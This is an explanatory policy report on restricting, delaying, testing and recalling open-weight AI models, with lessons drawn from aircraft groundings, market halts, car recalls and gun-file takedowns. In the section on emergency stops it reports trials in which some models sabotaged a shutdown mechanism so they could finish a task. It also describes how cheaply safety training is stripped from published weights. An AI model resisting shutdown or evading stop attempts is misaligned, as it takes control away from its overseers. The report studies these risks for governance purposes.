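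A full ban would be far more intrusive. Barnett considers interviews with AI researchers, searches of internet traffic for signs of secret training, and inspections that might include military sites. If countries did not trust the monitoring equipment, they might have to switch chips off and lose the safe uses too. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission. Perez notes that this would depend on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. The Fable suspension would give foreign buyers good reason to worry about Washington making that decision.

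Progress in training methods would make the limit hard to maintain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose governments began with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, as in the FRONTIER Act. To keep blocking models of the same ability after two years, they would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ at the slow rate, or 2.8 × 10²² at the fast one. The lower figure would bring far more ordinary research under surveillance. Barnett would therefore restrict some research as well as chips.

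Companies might also train a model across many small sites, and some countries might refuse inspections. Barnett points to the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. The precedent is encouraging, but chips are much easier to hide than missiles and have far more ordinary uses. Tracking chips makes sense even if no ban follows, because the records could help officials find the machines running a dangerous model. Restrictions on research need much stronger evidence of danger because they would stop people from studying ideas as well as building models.

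### Why waiting can be worth the cost

Harrow cannot take back Tern's weights once it publishes them, but if it keeps them private today, it can still publish them next year. Waiting is therefore valuable when more time would reveal whether the model is dangerous.

Suppose publishing Tern would bring society $1 billion in benefits if the model is safe. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a serious fault, in which case publication would cause a net loss of $8 billion. If Harrow publishes now, the expected result is

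0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $8 billion = $100 million

That is better than never publishing, which gives zero. But Harrow has another choice. It can keep Tern as a hosted model for six months, test it, and publish only if the tests find no serious fault. The delay would reduce the benefit of a safe release to $800 million. If the tests always found the fault, the expected result would be

0.9 × $800 million = $720 million

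Waiting is therefore worth $620 million more than publishing now, even though the tests have a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Situation | Publish now | Wait six months and then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tests always find the fault | $100 million | $720 million |
| Tests find it half the time | $100 million | $320 million |
| Tests always find it, but Harrow could recall Tern and limit the loss to $500 million | $850 million | $720 million |
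| Tests always find it, but a similar public model means that Tern would add only $800 million of net loss | $820 million | $720 million |

If Harrow could recall the model, publishing now would be better, because it could enjoy the benefits while watching for problems. Waiting also has no advantage if similar weights are already public or if people learn nothing from the delay. In this example, waiting is as good as publishing now only if the tests have at least a 22.5 percent chance of finding the fault.

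Harrow may not make the choice that is best for society. It loses customers while it waits, and a competitor may publish first, but other people would bear most of the damage from a bad release. These are reasons for a government to set a testing period, though by the same reasoning, a long delay would be hard to justify for a model that adds little to what people can already download.

### How to use the time before release

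A staged release lets the developer learn from early use before the release becomes irreversible. Harrow could begin with hosted access, then give the weights to a few approved laboratories, and finally publish them. The second stage needs strict security because the weights can leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did about a week after their controlled release.

Kimi K3 had a short hosted period of this kind. Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and published the weights by July 27. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, in between, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published an assessment of its hacking abilities. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. On a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in, while the best closed models averaged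 about twenty successes. However, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The comparison may understate K3's practical danger relative to closed models. The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers would face those safeguards. Anyone with K3's weights can try to remove its protections. Still, the tests found a meaningful gap in ability within days, so a short delay can produce useful information.

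Testing an open model before release should include versions that someone has tried to make dangerous. Zhang reports that OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025. On one test of biological knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, which is a reason for caution. But other open models already performed about as well, so the estimate of the added risk should be smaller. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, says existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

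Zhang proposes that testers state in advance what kind of attacker they are assuming, including the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. This would make the results much easier to judge. If a novice fails after a weekend with Tern, officials learn little about what a trained group could do in a year.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access to AI models. Models for learning could have open weights, and more capable models for research could require users to register. Only approved organisations could use frontier models, and developers would not publish the weights. An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capabilities, its autonomy, the seriousness of its uses and its safety record. If these criteria pointed to different tiers, the most restrictive would apply.

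Unlike an outright ban, this would preserve open access to less capable models. But the independent body would have great power over competition, and it would need to move models to a lower tier as the frontier advanced. It would also have trouble with K3, which might belong in the top tier because of its abilities but which anyone can already download.

### Safeguards that survive changes to the weights

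Developers could publish models with less risk if the safeguards stayed in place when someone altered the weights. Ordinary safety training does not achieve this. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed its safeguards for a few hundred dollars or less.

Newer methods try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, mainly by removing certain material from its training data. Researchers have found that this can make open models resist learning harmful behaviour from a few examples. Other researchers train models to resist harmful changes or to lose knowledge they already have. These results are encouraging, but it is much easier for a model to resist a brief attempt to change it than a skilled group that can keep trying for months with its own data.

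Leaving material out of the training data works better in some fields than others. A developer can remove specialised virology and still serve most customers well, but it cannot easily remove the knowledge needed for hacking, because programmers use much of the same knowledge to find and repair flaws. Toh and Jain would give broader access to models whose safeguards survive determined attempts to remove them. That condition is sensible if the testers spend as much time and money as a likely attacker would.

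### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026, reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open models drew public opposition from AI companies. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to oppose a ban and share an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 company signatories by August 2. Google and OpenAI had signed, although most of their models are closed (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic had not.

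The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that open models are still worth having because startups, universities and public bodies can use advanced AI without training their own, and customers can change suppliers and keep private data on their own machines. Many signatories have a financial interest in this position because they sell chips, computing or services that open models need, while companies that sell closed models have an interest in the opposite position.

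There is some evidence that smaller businesses depend on open models. The Little Tech Association's letter cited a survey of founders backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. Nearly half of the companies that responded used open models for most of the work in their live products. Researchers also benefit, because they can study how a model works internally and repeat an experiment on the same weights years later.

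The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They compare open weights with open-source software, in which many people can find and fix flaws. The comparison only partly works. Users of ordinary software have a reason to install a fix because it protects them, but a criminal with an unsafe model has good reason to keep the old version, and it usually harms other people.

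The Fable suspension strengthened the argument for independence. Three months earlier, Grogan (2026) had argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights does not have to worry about a vendor withdrawing it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries store the weights of a backup model and maintain enough chips to run it. They estimate this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing to train frontier models. Downloading the weights in advance matters because a government can close a download site as easily as it can cut off a hosted model.

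Local copies of a model could let hospitals keep working through a mistaken or hostile shutdown order, but they could also let criminals keep working through a justified one. Countries could reduce this conflict by using somewhat older models as backups. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need the most capable model. Drafting a hospital's discharge letters probably does not either. Countries could therefore have a useful backup without immediate access to every new frontier model's weights, although some defenders would still be at a disadvantage against attackers with better models.

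A ban on Chinese models would raise a different problem, because using a service in China is different from running downloaded weights in Ohio, where nobody in China needs to receive the customer's data or be able to switch the model off. Senator Tom Cotton expressed concern about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton, 2026). The Little Tech Association wanted the stricter rules to focus on foreign control and remote access. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that penalising open models at home would give other countries the lead in making them. An American ban also would not remove the copies of K3 that already exist in other countries.

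Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with encryption software, whose export the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s. The restrictions largely collapsed by 2000 because people could copy the software and publish the ideas behind it. The largest AI models are easier to control for now because models such as K3, unlike encryption software, do not run on ordinary computers. That difference will shrink as smaller models improve.

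### What evidence would decide between the sides

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm open models enable beyond what people can already do. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the best open models' performance about 15 percent behind closed ones and suggests that the gap could keep shrinking. That average cannot settle the question, because K3 was close to closed models on many of Moonshot's tests but well behind them at breaking into software. Investigators should record which model an attacker used, whether someone had altered it, and whether a closed model would have refused the same request. If serious attacks regularly succeed only because an open model was available, the case for restricting new ones becomes much stronger.

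Knowing where the harmful use takes place would also help. If nearly all of it runs through commercial hosts, governments could require those hosts to check customers and stop attacks, without preventing the publication of model weights. If most of it runs on private servers, controls after release will not do enough. Hosts could report misuse totals to regulators without handing over everyone's conversations, though use on private servers would remain much harder to measure.

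For cybersecurity, researchers could compare how quickly defenders repair newly found flaws after each major open release with how quickly attackers exploit them. If defenders were consistently faster, that would support the signatories' argument, especially if small organisations benefited as well as large companies with security teams. Longer tests of safeguards, with realistic budgets for the people trying to remove them, would show whether developers can publish some models more safely.

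The risk of biological weapons is harder to assess because governments cannot wait for a record of attacks to build up. The best evidence would come from controlled trials that compare how well people perform harmless substitute tasks with an open model, a closed model and ordinary reference material. If the open model made little difference even to skilled people with plenty of time, there would be a good case for publishing it. If it gave novices a large advantage, a government should block the release before anyone can download the model.

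## How do recalls and emergency stops work in other fields?

Officials and engineers have long stopped dangerous machines, and companies have recalled millions of cars and phones. These measures have worked best on machines that a few known people operate, less well on products in millions of homes, and worst on files that anyone can copy.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, according to what makes them difficult.

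The red button beside an escalator is a simple emergency stop. Anyone can see a person caught in the steps and may press the button, which is usually safe, but someone still has to do it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

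Operators have to shut down a refinery or chemical plant in a set order because it holds materials under heat and pressure. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic leak they wanted to prevent. Engineers work out the order in advance. Sensors and automatic valves bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold, and in a common design a loss of power triggers the same response.

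People can still misread the warning. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators saw high-pressure alarms but attributed them to a familiar fault, and a gas release killed four workers. Attackers can also target the controls. In 2017, investigators found malware at a Saudi plant that could reprogram the plant's safety system.

US law makes trained operators responsible for shutting down a plant. California also lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown, a rule it adopted after a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery. A federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor must ask a court to close it. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to 60 days if going to court first is impractical.

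When a train stops unexpectedly, the trains behind it must stop too, or they could run into it. In 1898 the rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rails. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. This is usually safer than stopping between stations, but passengers need to know that someone has heard them. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers saw no response to the alarm, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

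After a train stops, it also has to be kept from moving again. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes. The locomotive caught fire, and the firefighters shut it down, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure parked trains.

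AI agents need what Perez calls a distributed stop. The developer, the customer and the cloud company can each halt part of the system, but nobody can halt all of it, and the agent may work around an attempt to stop it. The four kinds of stop overlap. A hosted chatbot that only answers questions is about as safe to switch off as an escalator, though the danger is harder to see. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records needs to be shut down in a planned sequence, and stopping one that passes work to other companies' models requires coordination among the companies involved.

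The older cases include nothing like a model resisting shutdown. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so they could finish a task. Those trials used artificial dilemmas, and in a test built from realistic situations the rate was about 16 percent, among the lowest of any misbehaviour measured. People can also stop the ordinary software that carries out a model's commands. For now, the division of control among several companies is probably a bigger obstacle to a shutdown than resistance.

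### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and Europe's regulator followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe (Miller and Gillies, 2019), but it grounded them on March 13, before anyone had established the cause of the crashes. The FAA (2019) told foreign regulators that investigators had found new information indicating some similarities between the accidents.

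The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) took effect immediately. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. An order to stop an AI agent could similarly let it finish a step that would be dangerous to abandon.

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing had to change the flight-control software, and the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective action on existing aircraft before they flew again. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training, and aviation authorities in other countries reviewed the new design. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, operators had to test a sensor system and make a readiness flight with every aircraft before returning it to service. The original order set no date for the aircraft's return, but by the end airlines had a public list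 of requirements, and Anthropic had no such list in June 2026.

Enforcement was easy because an airliner carries a registration number and needs a crew, an airport and air traffic control. The FAA had also certified the design before the aircraft entered service, so it already had records and engineers to draw on. No US agency certifies AI models this way.

A stop that covers a whole industry is harder to defend in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A judge blocked it, criticising the department for assuming every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this did not breach the judge's order. A government that stopped every frontier model after an accident with one could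 face the same objection.

### Stopping the stock market

US stock exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500 share index falls a set percentage below the previous day's close, whatever the cause. Trading stops for 15 minutes at 7 percent and again at 13 percent, though these two pauses apply only before 3:25 p.m. At 20 percent, the markets close for the day. The exchanges wrote the rules after the 1987 crash, with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and have revised them since. Trading stopped under the 7 percent rule on four days in March 2020 and resumed each time after 15 minutes.

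A much shorter pause may be enough when computers are doing the trading. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic safeguard paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. This one case does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, but a mistaken five-second pause would have done little harm.

A threshold that people know in advance can also make them rush to act before it is reached. On January 4, 2016, China began halting stock trading when the market moved by 5 or 7 percent. Three days later, traders hurried to sell before a halt could stop them, and the market closed for the day after less than half an hour. Regulators dropped the system that evening. A rule that forced developers to withdraw an open-weight model after a particular test result could make people rush to save copies, as Civitai's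 advance notice did.

Market-wide trading halts don't stop one firm's faulty program if the index stays steady. In August 2012, Knight Capital's trading software began sending unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its engineers did not know which code was at fault and made things worse by removing the new code from servers where it was working properly. The firm had the authority to stop its own system, but its staff had no tested procedure for doing so.

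The SEC can also suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days. In the 1970s it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for provisional orders.

### Shutting down radio, telephones and mobile networks

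Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the US President much broader discretion. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the President can close radio stations. The President can close facilities for "wire communication" only if there is a war, or a threat of one, involving the United States. "Wire communication" originally meant telephones and telegraphs, but it arguably covers much of the internet. The President decides whether these conditions exist and does not have to convince a judge first.

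The government used these powers in the Second World War to take amateur radio operators off the air. No President has used them to close internet services. The power over wires ends six months after the war or threat does. Congress can end it sooner by a resolution without the President's signature, although a 1983 Supreme Court ruling makes it doubtful that such a resolution would be valid. Owners are entitled to compensation if the government takes over their equipment, but the provision does not clearly entitle them to any if the government only closes their station.

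In 2010, senators proposed a bill to create new emergency powers over computer networks, arguing that it would be more precise than the President's existing powers under section 706. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during protests in January 2011, and the senators' next version stated that no official could shut down the internet. Neither version became law. In 2020, Rand Paul proposed repealing the section 706 powers. He also blocked John Kennedy's AI bill in September 2026.

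The government has a separate procedure for shutting down mobile networks, mainly because terrorists can use phones to set off bombs. Officials adopted the procedure, called Standard Operating Procedure 303, in 2006, after the authorities cut off mobile service in New York's tunnels following the London bombings of July 2005. State homeland security officials or the federal Department of Homeland Security can request a shutdown in one tunnel or across a metropolitan area. A national coordinating centre asks questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then contacts the phone companies. When the danger has passed, the centre arranges for service to resume.

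The questions are not public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the procedure's text, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the government could withhold it to protect people's safety. The government later released a version with most of the text blacked out. Secrecy may stop a bomber from getting around the procedure, but it also prevents outsiders from judging what evidence officials consider sufficient.

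The group had asked for the document after BART, a rail operator in the San Francisco area, cut off mobile service in some of its stations for about three hours in August 2011 to disrupt a protest. BART controlled the underground equipment, so it did not need the federal procedure. The shutdown also prevented passengers from calling emergency services on their phones. California later required officials to get a court order before such a shutdown, with an exception for extreme emergencies.

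### Why car recalls miss so many cars

A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write to owners within 60 days and repair the cars for free. The agency can also order a recall, but it rarely has to. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 997 recalls of vehicles and equipment in 2025. Companies started 874 of them without the agency's influence.

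For vehicles recalled in 2024, the average completion rate was 73.4 percent, up from 67.0 percent for 2023. These rates slightly overstate the share of recalled cars that were repaired because, as NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains, the agency leaves out cars that are abroad, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach. If a company recalls 1,000 cars, 100 of which have been exported or scrapped, and repairs 630, the rate is 630 divided by 900, or 70 percent, even though the company has repaired only 63 percent of the recalled cars. NHTSA also cannot verify the figures that companies send it. Leaving out exported cars makes sense for US road safety, but a copy of model weights in another country can still do harm in the United States.

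Car recalls have comparatively high completion rates because each car has its own identification number and the states keep records of who owns it. Tires, child seats and other equipment lack such records, and their average completion rates in 2024 ranged from 12.3 to 57.3 percent. For consumer products, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives a correction rate of 65 percent across 865 recalls, but this includes stock that makers and shops still held. These recalls also work better when companies can contact buyers. Registria (2018) quotes the commission's figures for different kinds of notice: 6 percent when a company only issued a press release, and 50 percent when it contacted buyers directly. Registria sells product-registration services and so has an interest in that comparison, but CPSC (2018) also found direct notice the most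 effective method.

Even a good register goes out of date. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports that up to 30 percent of the unrepaired cars in older recalls change owner or address each year. In one pilot project, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of the registration records were wrong. Repair rates also fall when the remedy is delayed, from about 80 percent when it is available within 60 days to only about half when it takes a year.

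Contacting owners repeatedly through several channels works much better than sending one letter. Virginia's toll-road operator emailed about 37,000 account holders whose cars had dangerous Takata airbags, and got recall completion rates eight to ten times higher than other methods. Some carmakers found that having an owner's phone number doubled the completion rate. These comparisons come from pilot projects, not controlled trials. The airbags had also killed people, so owners had an unusually strong reason to respond.

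Australia got the best result by temporarily banning the registration of cars with unrepaired Takata airbags. NHTSA reports that 99.9 percent of the recall was completed. Because owners had to renew their registration every year, the government had a regular opportunity to require the repair.

### Recalls at a distance

A company can sometimes fix a product without getting it back, but the fix may not remove the danger even if it reaches nearly every unit. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer driving feature, and the remedy was a software update that added warnings and restrictions. Perez notes that every car stayed on the road. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving it.

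Samsung used software updates to support its recall of the Galaxy Note7, a phone whose batteries caught fire. It sold 3 million worldwide after the August 2016 launch, according to Samsung's *Our safety promise* (2017). When replacement phones also caught fire, Samsung ended production and offered refunds or exchanges. In November, Weiss (2016) reported in *Samsung* that owners had returned about 85 percent of the phones, and that an update would limit charging to 60 percent of capacity to encourage owners to return the rest. By December, Samsung had recovered more than 93 percent of the phones recalled in the United States. It then announced an update that would stop the remaining ones from charging or working as mobile devices.

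Samsung needed the phone networks to deliver that update. T-Mobile's *Samsung Note7 Recall* (2016) records that its customers began receiving it on December 27. Verizon at first refused to deliver it because some customers might have had no other phone in an emergency, but agreed a few weeks later.

By January 24, 2017, the US response rate had reached 97 percent. *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2017) contrasted this with the dangerously low response to many of the roughly 400 recalls the commission announces each year. The update may have persuaded some of the last owners, but most of the phones had been returned before it came out. Refunds, direct messages and fear of fire probably persuaded more people. Worldwide, a return rate of just over 96 percent still left more than 100,000 phones unaccounted for.

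### Gun files and encryption software

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take down those plans and nine other sets of files while the department decided whether weapons-export rules applied. The company complied, but the order recovered none of the copies already made. The company said people had already downloaded the pistol's files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

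The department took about two years to decide which rules applied. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions during the case. The majority reasoned that any files the company posted in the meantime would stay online more or less forever, even if the government eventually won. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a developer that wanted to publish a model's weights during its own lawsuit.

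In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the company publish. Several states sued, and a judge blocked publication on July 31, but the company had posted files a few days earlier and people had downloaded more copies. The company then began selling the files directly to American customers, which the export rules did not forbid. Since 2021, after another appeals court ruling, a Commerce Department rule has required a licence to post certain ready-to-print gun files online. Eight years of orders and lawsuits made the files less convenient to find, and may have had more effect on designs the company had not yet published.

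The US government had already had this experience with encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so customs officers opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges. Nobody knows how many copies existed by then, and the investigation did not remove them. MIT Press had also published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books, and people in Europe later scanned a newer edition and rebuilt the program. Printing Kimi K3's weights would be impractical, since they would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 weights to a page.

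A deletion order is more likely to work when only one company has the files. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, and Perez notes that the order depended on that statement.

### What would work for AI models?

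| Case | Who can act | Evidence | Speed | Who checks | Share reached | How it resumes or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA | Similarities between two crashes | Three days after the second crash | FAA | All aircraft flying in the US | Repairs, training and a test of each aircraft |
| Process plant | Operators, automatic systems, some regulators and courts | Readings or an imminent danger | Seconds to hours | Operators and safety agencies | One plant or unit | Operators follow a restart procedure |
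| Railway | Crews and controllers, alerted by passengers | A visible hazard or a signal | Seconds to minutes | Controllers | One train and those near it | Controllers clear the line |
| Stock market | Exchanges, under automatic rules | A fall in the index | Seconds | Exchanges and the SEC | All US stock trading | After 15 minutes or the next day |
| Section 706 | President | A proclaimed war or emergency | No set time | No set procedure | Whatever the President orders | The President or Congress ends it |
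| Mobile networks | State or federal security officials | Secret criteria | Not public | A national centre | One tunnel up to a whole city | The centre arranges it |
| Car recall | Carmaker or NHTSA | A safety defect or breach | Letters within 60 days | NHTSA, using company figures | 73.4 percent for 2024 | The owner gets a free repair |
| Galaxy Note7 | Samsung and the CPSC | Battery fires | About four months | Samsung and the CPSC | 97 percent in the US | Owners got a refund or exchange |
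| Gun files | State Department | Possible breach of export rules | Days | Nobody could check copies | The official page | Licences and lawsuits |

A government could borrow much from these cases for hosted models. It could publish repair conditions and test the model before a full restart, as the FAA did, though it would have no certified design to start from and often no evidence as clear as two crashes. Harrow could also set automatic limits that slowed Tern for a few minutes when its agents suddenly sent far more traffic than usual. Unlike a market-wide halt, this would leave users free to move to another model. An attacker could also keep traffic just below the limit.

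A government could adapt the mobile-network procedure by having one office check whether an order is genuine and then contact every company running the model. This would be harder than a phone shutdown, which covers one area and a few licensed carriers, because Tern may run in several countries. The criteria for a shutdown should be public where possible, so that people can tell whether officials are using the power for emergencies or against protests. The most practical lessons from plants and railways are to rehearse the shutdown sequence and make sure that what has stopped stays stopped. But nobody can yet calculate how an agent will behave, as engineers can for a train or a chemical.

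A recall like those for cars could work for model weights only while the developer can keep a register of who has them. Harrow could give each of ten approved laboratories a slightly different copy of Tern, record where it was installed and contact the laboratories repeatedly if it found a fault. The differences would serve as serial numbers and might help to identify the source of a leak. Strangers who obtained the file would have no registration to renew and no reason to answer a letter. A car owner usually wants the repair and cannot duplicate the car, while someone using Tern for fraud wants to keep it and can copy it in hours. Repairing 73 percent of faulty cars therefore prevents many accidents, but deleting 73 percent of a model's copies may not prevent even one attack, because people can keep using and copying the rest.

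The Note7 update worked because Samsung controlled the phone's software and the networks could deliver it. Harrow could send a similar update to customers who ran Tern in Harrow's program, but not to people who ran the weights in other software. The gun files and PGP are closer comparisons, and in both cases the government acted after the files had spread. But a 3D printer costs a few hundred dollars and PGP ran on a home computer, while most people who want to run K3 still have to use a company that can receive a government order.
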